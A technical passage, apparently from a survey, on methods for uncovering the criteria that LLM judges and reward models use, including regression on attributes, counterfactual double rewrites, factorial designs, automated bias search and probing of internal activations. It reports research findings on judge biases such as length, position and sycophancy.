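The method was built for human labels, and some of the work is easier with an AI judge. The features depend only on the responses, so the researcher can reuse the same set for "caring", "better" and any other directive. The researcher can also fit the judge's probabilities, averaged over both display orders, instead of single votes.

Correctness needs to be measured separately because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a response is right, as Movva and colleagues note. In JudgeProfile, correctness had one of the largest average weights, so a study of an AI judge that relied only on embeddings could miss a major criterion. To avoid this, researchers can have a capable model check each response for errors, then include the result in the regression.

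Controlling for length is also a choice, because a preference for long answers may be part of how the judge interprets the instruction. For example, a judge might take "caring" to include giving someone time and attention. Researchers working with human labels usually treat a preference for long answers as a nuisance. Fitting the model with and without length shows how much each of the other weights changes when length is included.

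The judge's own explanations are another source of attributes. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had four AI judges compare 2,000 pairs from each of two collections of school essays. For each pair, the judge picked the better essay, then named the qualities on which it was better, without a list to choose from. Another model grouped the judges' phrases into shared qualities. A statistical model then scored each essay on each quality, so that the total predicted the verdicts and the separate scores predicted which qualities the judge would mention. A quality has a large influence on the verdicts if essays' scores on it vary widely.

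The judges named many of the same qualities but differed in how much each one counted. On persuasive essays, the spread for control of the thesis was between 0.94 and 1.01 for all four judges, while the spread for control of individual sentences ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. The explanations added only modest information. Knowing the estimated gap between two essays reduced the error in predicting which qualities a judge would cite by 3–23%, compared with knowing only how often it usually cited them. This method can't detect a quality that a judge never mentions, and the prompt told judges to disregard length, so the autoencoder is better for finding influences that a judge doesn't report.

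### Attributes that move together

Suppose the more sympathetic reply is also the longer one in 95% of pairs. With records of +1 and −1 and an even balance, the two attributes have a correlation $r$ of 0.9. Compared with unrelated attributes, the standard error of each weight grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.81}} \approx 2.3$$

The earlier study of 400 pairs could reliably detect a weight of 0.28 on sympathy. Here the smallest detectable weight would be about 0.64, and detecting 0.28 would take more than five times as many pairs. Also, when the estimate of one weight is too high, the estimate of the other tends to be too low. One half of the data might give 1.1 for sympathy and 0.1 for length, and the other half 0.2 and 1.0. When the two weights vary this much but their sum stays close to 1.2, the data show that the judge likes replies that are both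 sympathetic and long, but provide almost no evidence about which quality it likes.

Ridge regression, which Cao and colleagues used, is a common way to stabilize the estimated weights of attributes that move together. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 0.6 and 0.6 have a smaller sum of squares than 1.2 and 0, so the fit tends to split the credit equally between two such attributes. The results are stable and look sensible even if the judge ignores one of the two. In JudgeProfile, "depth" had the smallest average weight of all 87 attributes, but judges may still value depth, because its share of the weight could have gone to explanatory depth, detail level, breadth or informativeness, which were also on the list.

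A long list of attributes can contain much less information than it appears to. Arnaudo and colleagues measured this on online debates, using a statistic that estimates how many independent dimensions a set of attributes covers. Sixteen attributes that GPT-5.4 proposed without seeing any debates covered about four dimensions, while sixteen found by comparing actual exchanges covered about eight. The paper's method also drops attributes whose scores can't be estimated precisely from the data, though a dropped attribute may still matter to the judge.

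Until new pairs or edits pull two such attributes apart, it is more honest to report one weight for both.

### Attributes nobody measured

If an attribute is missing from the regression, the ones that accompany it take some of its credit. In a linear regression with one measured and one missing attribute, the measured attribute's weight comes out as

$$\hat{w}_1 = w_1 + w_2\,s$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the true weights and $s$ is the average change in the missing attribute for each unit of the measured one. In a logistic regression this is only approximate. The caring judge's weight of 0.6 on length could arise this way. Suppose its true weight is 0.1 on length and 1.0 on engaging with the details of the woman's situation, and the longer reply engages more in 75% of pairs and less in 25%. Then $s$ is 0.5, and the estimated weight on length is $0.1 + 1.0 \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

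Measuring an attribute badly has a similar effect. If the annotator names the wrong reply as more sympathetic in a fifth of pairs, the regression estimates a true weight of 1.2 as about 0.7, and adds some of the difference to the weights of attributes that tend to accompany sympathy. Length is likely to be one of them, because a program counts words without error. A regression can therefore make a judge look more superficial than it is. A researcher should have a second annotator repeat the sympathy readings and check how often the two agree before concluding that length counts more than sympathy.

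If an attribute's weight changes sign from one source of pairs to another, the regression may be missing another attribute. In JudgeProfile, choosing the wordier response matched the reference labels 79% of the time in the Nectar dataset and 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. Those figures describe the labels, not any judge's weights, but a judge whose weight on length reversed in the same way would probably be reacting to something else that accompanied longer responses in one dataset and shorter responses in the other. The penalty for mentioning sustainability in Community Alignment is a similar case, where the missing attribute was relevance to the question. If that explanation is right, adding a relevance score to the regression should shrink the penalty.

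### Weights that depend on the question

Suppose the judge has a weight of 0.8 on concrete steps for questions about tax problems and −0.8 for questions from people in mourning. If half the questions are of each kind, the fitted weight will be close to zero, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that steps don't matter. Fitting the two kinds of question separately reveals the difference. A single regression can also reveal it if the researcher adds a term $v\,g\,d$, where $g$ is 1 for questions about mourning and 0 for the rest, and $d$ is the difference in steps. The fit would then give a basic weight of 0.8 and a $v$ of −1.6.

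The effect of one attribute can depend on another. For example, a judge might favour concrete steps only in a reply that also acknowledges feelings. To capture this interaction, the researcher has to multiply the values for steps and feelings within each reply, then subtract reply B's product from reply A's. Multiplying the difference in steps by the difference in feelings doesn't work, because both differences change sign when the replies swap places. Their product stays the same, so the term can't favour either reply.

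Movva and colleagues found large variation of this sort between people. Annotators in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs on average, yet an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. They used a model that gives each annotator a separate weight, drawn from a distribution whose mean and spread are estimated from the data. For an AI judge, the same model can give each kind of question its own weight.

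In most preference data, how much each attribute counts seems to vary only modestly with the question. Movva and colleagues used embeddings to add terms for the interaction between prompt and response, which raised the average AUC from 0.717 to 0.726. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674. The weights may vary more for a vague value word like "caring" than for a general preference, because what counts as caring depends heavily on who is asking and why.

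If a more flexible model, such as a reward model fine-tuned on the judge's verdicts, predicts new verdicts much better than the weighted sum does, the list lacks an attribute or the weights vary with the question. To find out which, the researcher can read the 50 pairs where the weighted sum most confidently predicted the wrong winner. If the replies the judge chose share a feature that isn't on the list, that feature belongs in the next regression. If most of these pairs are replies to people in mourning, the weights probably need to be different for such replies.

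## Testing a criterion by changing only that feature

A regression on existing replies can give length a weight of 0.6 even if length hardly affects the judge's verdict, because longer replies also tend to engage more with the person's situation. A more direct test is to lengthen one reply, change nothing else, and run the judge again. The original and the edited reply form a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of a response that ideally differ in only one attribute.

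The quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect, which Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, apply to reward models. Let $R$ be the score for a response to the prompt $X$, $Y(1)$ the response with the attribute, and $Y(0)$ the same response without it. Then

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

The average effect of an attribute on the judge's score may depend on whether it is calculated over all replies, only those that already have the attribute, or only those that lack it. For example, removing the sympathy from a reply written around it may lower the score more than adding a line of sympathy to a list of steps raises it. A developer who wants to know how much a model's scores would improve if it learned to add sympathy needs the average effect on replies that lack it.

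The naive estimate of an attribute's effect is the average score of replies with it minus the average score of replies without it. This estimate is wrong whenever the two groups differ in something else the judge rewards, and collecting more replies doesn't fix this.

### Rewriting twice

No dataset contains both versions of the same reply, so someone has to write the missing one. Language models can do this cheaply, but they rarely change only what the instruction names. They also correct typos and tidy the formatting, and a judge may reward that. Reber and colleagues' method, called RATE, removes most of this extra effect with a second rewrite:

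1. Take a reply and note whether it has the attribute.
2. Ask a model to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask the model to switch the attribute back in the rewritten version.
4. Have the judge score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average the differences over many replies.

Suppose a judge that scores replies for caring gives one reply 5.0. A rewriter adds a line acknowledging the woman's feelings, but it also fixes a clumsy sentence and splits a long paragraph. The new version scores 6.4. When the rewriter removes the line and keeps the other changes, the reply scores 5.9. The other changes therefore raised the score by 0.9, and the line raised it by only 0.5, not the 1.4 that comparing the first rewrite with the original would suggest.

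In symbols, let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be the rewrite of reply $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. The difference for reply $i$ is

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)) & \text{if the reply lacks the attribute} \\ R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if the reply has it} \end{cases}$$

Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is correct in expectation under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Second, the score is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and everything the rewriter leaves alone, and one that depends on what it changes incidentally. The incidental part then has the same expected value in both rewrites, so it cancels on average when one score is subtracted from the other.

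The paper's samples include a case where the method works and one where it doesn't. In the first, the original reply asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. Told to make the reply more positive, the rewriter explained the service instead, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The rewrite back to a negative tone kept the explanation and scored 0.094. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would attribute the full 0.031 increase to positive tone, though most of it came from answering the question. Comparing the two rewrites attributes only 0.014 to tone.

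In the other sample, the rewriter made the tone negative by turning a list of what a criminal justice degree can do for someone into a list of what it can't do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the rewriter restored the positive tone. The first rewrite changed the text's claims along with its tone, and the second changed both back, so the double rewrite counts the whole 0.070 difference between them as an effect of tone. Edits for sympathy could easily have the same problem if adding sympathy also softens the advice and removing it makes the advice blunter.

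The assumption about sums fails if a judge rewards sympathy only in well-written replies. RATE would then measure the effect of sympathy in polished text, which could be larger than its effect in the rough replies the judge usually scores.

A smaller problem is that one version has been through the rewriter once and the other twice. If the extra polish from the second pass in the example raised the score by another 0.1, the true effect of sympathy would be 0.6, and the estimate of 0.5 would be too low. For replies that start out sympathetic, the estimate would be too high, so starting with equal numbers of sympathetic and unsympathetic replies should roughly cancel the error.

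### How far the simpler estimates miss

To check RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. For this review, comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, suggests that it has no effect. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew more negative with more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

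Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since length alone shouldn't make a review count as more positive. The researchers gradually changed the mix of about 9,000 reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of the effect of length rose sharply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate barely changed. They also tested helpfulness, which should have a real effect, on 5,148 responses scored by the reward model ArmoRM. The naive estimate grew as helpful responses became more likely to be complex, although the reward model was the same throughout. The RATE estimate changed much less.

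On widely used reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias towards length may be mostly an artefact of naive measurement. A team had built one of the models to correct an earlier model's biases, including its bias towards length. RATE's estimates suggest that the new model improved on length less than the naive figures indicated, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

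Both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60 at the time, so a test on a few hundred replies costs almost nothing apart from the calls to the judge.

### From scores to verdicts

Many judges pick a winner and give no score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) adapted RATE for such judges by showing the judge both rewrites and recording how often it chose the one with more of the feature, a share they call the skew. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each, on four reward models and three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Three people also judged each pair.

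The prompted judges chose the more sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, and people chose it about half the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Measuring disagreement on each pair is useful because a judge and a group of people could each choose the longer version half the time and still disagree on every question.

Skew shows which way a feature shifts the judge's verdict, but it can greatly overstate how much the feature matters. If two versions differ only in one line of sympathy, a consistent judge with a very slight preference for sympathy would choose the sympathetic version every time, because nothing else distinguishes them. The skew would be 100%, even if the same judge ignored sympathy whenever the replies differed in anything more important.

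A researcher can measure the size of the effect by comparing each version with the same third reply. With the made-up weights from the first example, reply A, which acknowledges the woman's feelings, beats reply B about 69% of the time. Removing the sympathy, which has a weight of 1.2, lowers that to about 40%. Against a much worse reply, the same edit lowers A's win rate only from 98% to 94%. Because the effect on the win rate depends on the opponent, opponents should come from the pairs the judge will see in use. The change in log-odds is 1.2 in both cases, so it is a better number to compare with a regression weight.

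A sensible plan is to show the judge the two versions together to learn the direction of the effect, then compare each version with several other replies to learn its size. Each comparison needs both display orders and a control run with the instruction "choose the better reply".

### Edits need concrete instructions

Asking a model to "make this reply more caring" is a poor way to find out which criteria a judge uses to assess caring, because it leaves the meaning of "caring" up to the rewriting model. That model might add sympathy, drop a criticism, recommend a counsellor and write fifty more words. If the judge prefers the new version 95% of the time, the researcher learns that the rewriter and the judge apply similar criteria, but not what those criteria are. If both are versions of the same model, that agreement is unsurprising.

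Reber and colleagues point out that an instruction to make a response "more helpful" produces different rewrites from one that adds "providing additional relevant information or clarification". Changing the instruction changes the attribute under test. Even a plain word like "longer" can change other features. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the original response says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A judge might prefer it for its length, practical advice or technical terms.

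For the caring judge, a better instruction is "add one sentence that names the feeling the person described, and leave every other sentence as it is". A program can check that the other sentences haven't changed. If they haven't, there is no polishing to cancel, so one edit is enough. The new sentence still makes the reply longer, so the researcher also needs a third version, which adds an equally long sentence that expresses no feeling, such as a remark that there are several ways to stay in touch. The difference in how the judge rates the two longer versions is the effect of naming the feeling.

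Some replies can't sensibly be rewritten to have the attribute being tested. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes in a negative tone, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". *RewardExplainer* (2026) addresses this by having a model check whether a feature applies to a response and find the relevant passage before anyone edits it. It compares this procedure with a direct instruction to add or remove the feature, and with an untargeted edit. The untargeted edit is also a useful control for the caring judge. If untargeted edits change the verdict as often as edits to sympathy do, the apparent effect of sympathy is mostly noise.

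Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) accept in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that a model's edits only approximate a change in one quality, because making an answer clearer may also make it longer. They train reward models on pairs of answers that differ in one quality, then pair the same answers with an unrelated question and label them as ties. Researchers could also use unrelated questions to test a judge. If it still prefers the more sympathetic of two answers when the question is about tax rates, it is rewarding sympathetic wording regardless of whether the question calls for it.

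Another option is to keep the reply the same and change the instruction. In *PRISM* (not the dataset of that name), Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) ask a judge to give an attribute more or less weight than usual. In one example, GPT-5.6-sol scored a one-line news summary 6 out of 10. It lowered the score to 5 when asked to give more weight to how much of the important content the summary included, and raised it to 7 when asked to give this less weight. With a judge called Jev, such instructions moved the scores more than repeat runs did for all 14 attributes tested. The ratio ranged from 1.24 for hedging to 4.14 for copying from the source.

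This method needs no rewriter, but it measures how a judge responds to being told to reweight an attribute, which may have little to do with how much the attribute counted before. Much of Jev's response was the same whether it was told to give an attribute more weight or less. For six attributes, Yamamoto and Kuroki compared both instructions with one to give the attribute its usual weight. Both shifted the score from that baseline, and the shift they had in common was 0.89 times as large as the shift that separated them.

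### Changing two features at once

Editing one feature at a time can't show whether its effect depends on another feature. A factorial design tests every combination. With two features that are each present or absent, it needs four versions of each reply. Here are invented average scores from a caring judge:

| | No concrete steps | Concrete steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings not acknowledged | 4.0 | 4.2 |
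| Feelings acknowledged | 5.0 | 6.4 |

Acknowledging feelings adds 1.0 to a reply without steps and 2.2 to a reply with them, so its main effect, the average of the two, is 1.6. The main effect of steps is the average of 0.2 and 1.4, or 0.8. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of acknowledging feelings:

$$(6.4 - 4.2) - (5.0 - 4.0) = 1.2$$

This judge values steps mainly when they come with sympathy. The table also shows that it scores sympathy alone higher than steps alone, at 5.0 compared with 4.2. Someone who tested the effect of adding steps only in unsympathetic replies would have found a difference of 0.2 and concluded that steps hardly matter.

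Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. With the same number of replies in each of the four groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction takes about four times as many replies as detecting a main effect of the same size. Factorial tests are therefore best reserved for combinations that seem likely to matter, such as two attributes that nearly always appear together in ordinary replies.

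### Sympathy against precedent

Legal scholars have used factorial designs to find out what influences human judges' decisions, and the same materials can be used to test a language model. In an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Half saw a precedent that supported the conviction, and half saw one that supported reversing it. The defendant either regretted the war and had joined a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no obvious bearing on the legal question of whether a person who aids war crimes must have directed the aid specifically at the crimes.

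In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four conditions. They compared its decisions with those of the judges and of 91 law students. The table shows how much each factor changed the share of convictions upheld, in percentage points, according to their linear regression.

| | Precedent supports reversal | Defendant is unsympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | +15 | +35 |
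| Law students | −32 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | −22 | −6 |

The precedent shifted the decisions of GPT-4o and the students in the expected direction, and the defendant's character had little effect on them. The judges, by contrast, were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. The groups differed most when the two factors conflicted. With a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time and the judges only about 40% of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so reading those reasons would not have revealed its influence.

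Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no effect on its decisions, and precedent no longer had one. When they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar, the defendant's character did affect its answers. They describe this as more like a human judge, but they report that GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

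Of eight runs of the experiment on other models that could read all the documents in full, three showed a sympathy effect like the judges', one showed the reverse and four showed none. GPT-4o had read summaries of the longest documents, and Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries left out the subtle signs of the defendant's character. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the materials, because they place those signs in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

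The sympathy factor also combines several features. One defendant was a Croat and the other a Serb, and they differed in remorse and in their conduct after the war. If a model treats them differently, the experiment can't show which of these differences was responsible. The 25 runs measure only how consistently one model decides one case. Learning how it decides other cases would require testing it on a sample of them.

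The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), gave GPT-5 a more ordinary dispute, a car accident case that 61 federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Klerman and Spamann. The court had to apply either Kansas law, which capped part of the damages at $250,000, or Nebraska law, which allowed the full $750,000. The design varied three factors independently: the state whose court heard the case, the state where the accident happened, and which party was more sympathetic. GPT-5 chose the legally correct law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

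The judges applied Kansas law in only 31% of their cases, although it was correct in 46%, which suggests that they disliked its cap on an injured woman's compensation. Their choices had seemed almost random until the researchers looked at which law they had chosen. The researchers could detect this pattern because they had made each state's law correct in about half the cases. If Nebraska law had always been correct, a judge who chose it out of dislike for the cap would have seemed to be following the law.

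The judges applied the cap less often than the law called for, by 17 percentage points in South Dakota, where the law is a flexible standard, and by 8 in Wyoming, where it is a fixed rule. With roughly 30 judges per state, that difference could easily be chance. The laws also point to different places, Wyoming's to where the accident happened and South Dakota's, in this experiment, to where both parties lived. Any real difference between the states could therefore come from the law's flexibility or its content. Separating the two would require comparing a fixed rule with a flexible standard that points to the same place.

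GPT-5's perfect record also makes its other criteria harder to find. When one criterion decides every case, we can't see whether any other would matter in a closer one. A dangerous mistake in one of two replies causes the same problem.

### Searching for unwanted criteria at scale

Hand-made edits can test only features that someone has thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. It starts with seven known biases and pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. A large model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answer to give it one of the biased features. When the judge under study wrongly prefers the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on its reasoning. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates. To test each proposal, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench, where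 the correct answer is known. If the judge makes more errors than before, the bias joins the list and the next round begins.

Within four rounds, the search found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small open models. These included preferences for unusual information and for answers that match the source text exactly. Edits based on these biases raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The largest increase was 11.1 points, in mathematics.

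Those counts are probably too high. A bias counts as valid if the error rate rises at all, so an edit with no real effect would pass nearly half the time by luck. The test also compares a single rewritten answer with the original, which gave a misleading result in the typo experiment, so some of the increase in errors may come from the teacher's better prose. Lai and colleagues found that a more capable teacher discovered more biases and caused more errors, and took this as a sign that the biases were real, but a teacher that simply wrote better would have had the same effect.

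They also checked whether the rewritten answers won because they were longer. On RewardBench, the edits had raised two judges' error rates by about 21 points on average. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length, the increase was only 2.2 points. Length could therefore explain most of the increase, although the researchers conclude that it was not the main cause, because some of the effect survived. The check is hard to interpret either way, because cutting an answer short can also remove its ending or the added feature.

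The same team used ten of the biases to build JudgeBench-Pro, a set of 1,178 pairs. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of them, and the best of five models was wrong on 20.4%. The researchers had kept only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, got wrong in both display orders. The set is therefore good for comparing judges on difficult pairs but not for estimating how often they fail on ordinary ones.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, instead test a fixed list of 12 biases with their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. Seven concern the surface of a response: length, citations, formatting, confidence, sycophancy, emotional tone and concrete detail. The others are display order, gender, race, a claim that most people prefer one response, and a phrase between the responses that makes the later one look like a second thought. For the surface features, a model removes the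 feature from the response that people preferred and adds it to the other one. Because the model rewrites both responses, general polishing should favour neither. A stronger model then discards pairs in which the edit seems to have changed which response is better.

The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the edit and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the edit}}$$

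Among 18 judges and reward models, the rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging. Length, display order and attractive formatting caused some of the most persistent problems. Accuracy on the original pairs predicted robustness poorly, since two reward models that were both right about 83% of the time had rates of 11.4% and 23.3%.

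The rate counts only changes from right to wrong, so a judge whose verdicts are merely unstable will also have a positive rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, and its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Prometheus-7B went from right to wrong on 1,251 pairs and from wrong to right on 352, and its accuracy fell by 20 points. Noise could explain most of Claude's changes but not most of Prometheus's. Running the judge again on the unedited pairs would show how many verdicts change without any edit.

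In both projects, the researchers can call a feature a bias because they know which response should win. "Choose the more caring reply" has no known right answer, and whoever wrote the instruction may have wanted emotional tone. The edits are still useful if the researcher counts the verdicts that move towards the feature and those that move away from it, without calling either a mistake. Suppose that under this instruction, adding emotional tone to one reply moves 12% of verdicts towards that reply and 4% away from it, a net shift of 8 points. If the net shift under "choose the better reply" is 2 points, the other 6 come from the word "caring".

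## Looking for the criteria inside the model

If adding sympathy to a reply doesn't change a judge's verdict, the edit alone can't show why. The judge may have failed to detect the sympathy, or detected it and given it no weight. A clearer instruction might fix the second problem but probably not the first. To tell them apart, a researcher needs the judge's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The researcher can also change the activations directly, which avoids the side effects of having another model rewrite the reply.

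### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to find out whether they carry a given piece of information. A probe for sympathy takes five steps:

1. An annotator records which reply in each of several hundred pairs is more sympathetic.
2. The judge reads every pair in both display orders, and the researcher saves each layer's activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the judge answers.
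3. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the activations with B first from those with A first, which cancels anything that is the same in both orders.
4. The researcher fits a logistic classifier to these differences, one layer at a time.
5. The researcher tests the classifier on new pairs, then repeats the whole procedure with the labels shuffled.

If $x$ is the difference in activations, the classifier is

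$$P(\text{A is more sympathetic}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v \cdot x}}$$

where $v$ contains one weight for each number in $x$. In Gemma 3 27B, that is 5,376 weights. With only 400 pairs, so many weights can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so only accuracy on new pairs counts. The version trained on shuffled labels should be right about half the time. If it does much better, something is wrong with the test. For example, the researcher may have picked the best layer by looking at the test pairs.

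The probe can also succeed by detecting length, if the more sympathetic reply is usually longer. A simple check is to test it on pairs where the more sympathetic reply is shorter.

### Information the verdict may not use

A model can encode tone without using it, so a probe for sympathy could be 90% accurate even on a judge that always picks the longer reply. A useful check is to run the same probe while the model answers an irrelevant question, such as which reply contains more commas. If the probe detects sympathy just as well then, its success when the instruction is "choose the more caring reply" is little evidence of how the judge interprets "caring".

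Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish between information a probe can decode, activations that change the verdict when edited, and information the judge used to reach its original verdict. Their experiments provide evidence of the first two but leave the third open.

Testing for an effect on the verdict requires an intervention while the judge is running. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer and $u$ the probe's direction, which is $v$ scaled to length 1. The researcher can remove the direction or strengthen it:

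$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h + \alpha u$$

The first formula removes the activations' component along $u$, and the second adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of $u$. A third method, patching, copies in activations from another run, such as one with the replies swapped. Each test needs a control that makes the same change with a random direction or a random part of the model.

For the caring judge, the most useful test is to remove the sympathy direction and refit the logistic formula to the new verdicts. If the weight on acknowledging feelings falls from 1.2 to 0.3 and the other weights barely change, the verdicts probably depended on that direction. If nothing changes, the judge may still have used sympathy, because the same information can exist elsewhere in the model. Strengthening the direction gives weaker evidence, since a large $\alpha$ can produce activations that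 never occur in normal use.

Estimating effects without intervening on the model takes less computation but is unreliable. Mukherjee and Sitaram calculated how much each part of a judge contributes directly to its output, then disabled the parts and compared the results. Across 41 judges, the two methods' rankings of the parts had a correlation of only 0.31. About 82% of the effect they studied was indirect, passing through other parts of the model that the calculation leaves out.

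The parts of a judge model that evaluate a text may be partly separate from those that express the result. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a small set of connections that judges used across tasks. Disabling these connections destroyed the models' ability to judge, but in most models it damaged the factual knowledge tested much less than disabling a random set of the same size and type. When a judge gave inconsistent answers in different output formats, the cause was in the parts that turn the evaluation into an answer. A rubric recovered from verdicts may therefore include quirks of the answer format.

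### Preferences that don't reach the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict still contains the information needed for the right one. They studied 64 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters. Fifty were judges that compared pairs of answers on eight benchmarks. The hardest benchmark was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look better. The probes learned to predict which answer people had preferred. The table shows average agreement with the human labels, in per cent.

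| Method | LLMBar, adversarial | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 48.3 | 57.7 |
| Verdict averaged over both orders | 45.6 | 62.5 |
| Probe using one reading per layer | 75.8 | 69.4 |
| Probe using the full activations | 84.6 | 72.1 |
| Classifier that sees only length | 80 | 66 |

The full probe beat the averaged verdict by 39 points on LLMBar, but the comparison favoured the probe because it had learned from human labels on the same benchmark and the judge hadn't. A classifier trained on the same labels got 80% from length alone. The stronger evidence is that the probe was still right 68.6% of the time when the influence of length and eight other surface features was removed before training, compared with 50.7% when the labels were shuffled. So the activations contained something about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect, though some of it could still be surface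 features that nobody measured.

The benefit was largest where length predicted the human labels well. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where it didn't, the smaller probe did slightly worse than averaging the verdicts over both orders. Probes also gave no advantage on two datasets where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, and a probe trained on one benchmark couldn't simply be reused on another.

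These probes recover what people preferred, which may differ greatly from what the judge rewards. A researcher who wants the judge's criteria has to train probes on attributes and then intervene on the model. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this for position and length in 41 judges. They disabled attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between places in the text. Disabling the heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%.

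Researchers found a direction for length in each judge's activations and removed it. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, which suggests a slight preference for shorter answers. Length was therefore a criterion that could be located inside the model. But removing it left agreement with human labels unchanged, so a developer who deletes an unwanted criterion can't assume that a better one will replace it.

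The experiments also give a good reason to include the middle layers in a search for criteria. Patching first changed the verdict at a median of 58% of the way through the layers, while the verdict became directly readable only at about 91%. The 58% figure is approximate because it comes from ten depths and at most twelve pairs per judge.

### Features without useful names

A probe can find only what someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder trained on the activations needs no labels, but someone has to work out what its features mean.

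In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each prompt defined the criterion and gave a five-level rubric. The researchers then looked for features near the end of each model that were active more often on summaries experts had rated highly, or more often on summaries experts had rated poorly. They found 42 to 87 such features per criterion in Gemma and 44 to 75 in Qwen. In seven of eight cases, probes trained on these features agreed with the experts better than the judge's own score did.

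The biggest gap was on fluency, where agreement with the experts was −0.42 for Gemma's scores and 0.56 for the probe's. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The rubric may have caused some of Gemma's disagreement with the experts, because it penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

The selected features differed by criterion. When Haldar and colleagues selected features for the same criterion on two halves of the data, the overlap averaged 0.86 for Gemma and 0.83 for Qwen. For two different criteria, it averaged 0.62 for Gemma and 0.40 for Qwen. They conclude that the judges represent the criteria separately. However, the expert ratings used to select the features also differed by criterion, so the sets of features could have differed even if the activations were identical.

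Gemma's features would be hard to turn into a rubric because their descriptions in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, refer to numbers and code rather than anything an editor would look for in a summary. The study also didn't intervene on the features, so it can't show that the judges used them.

### Reward models built from readable features

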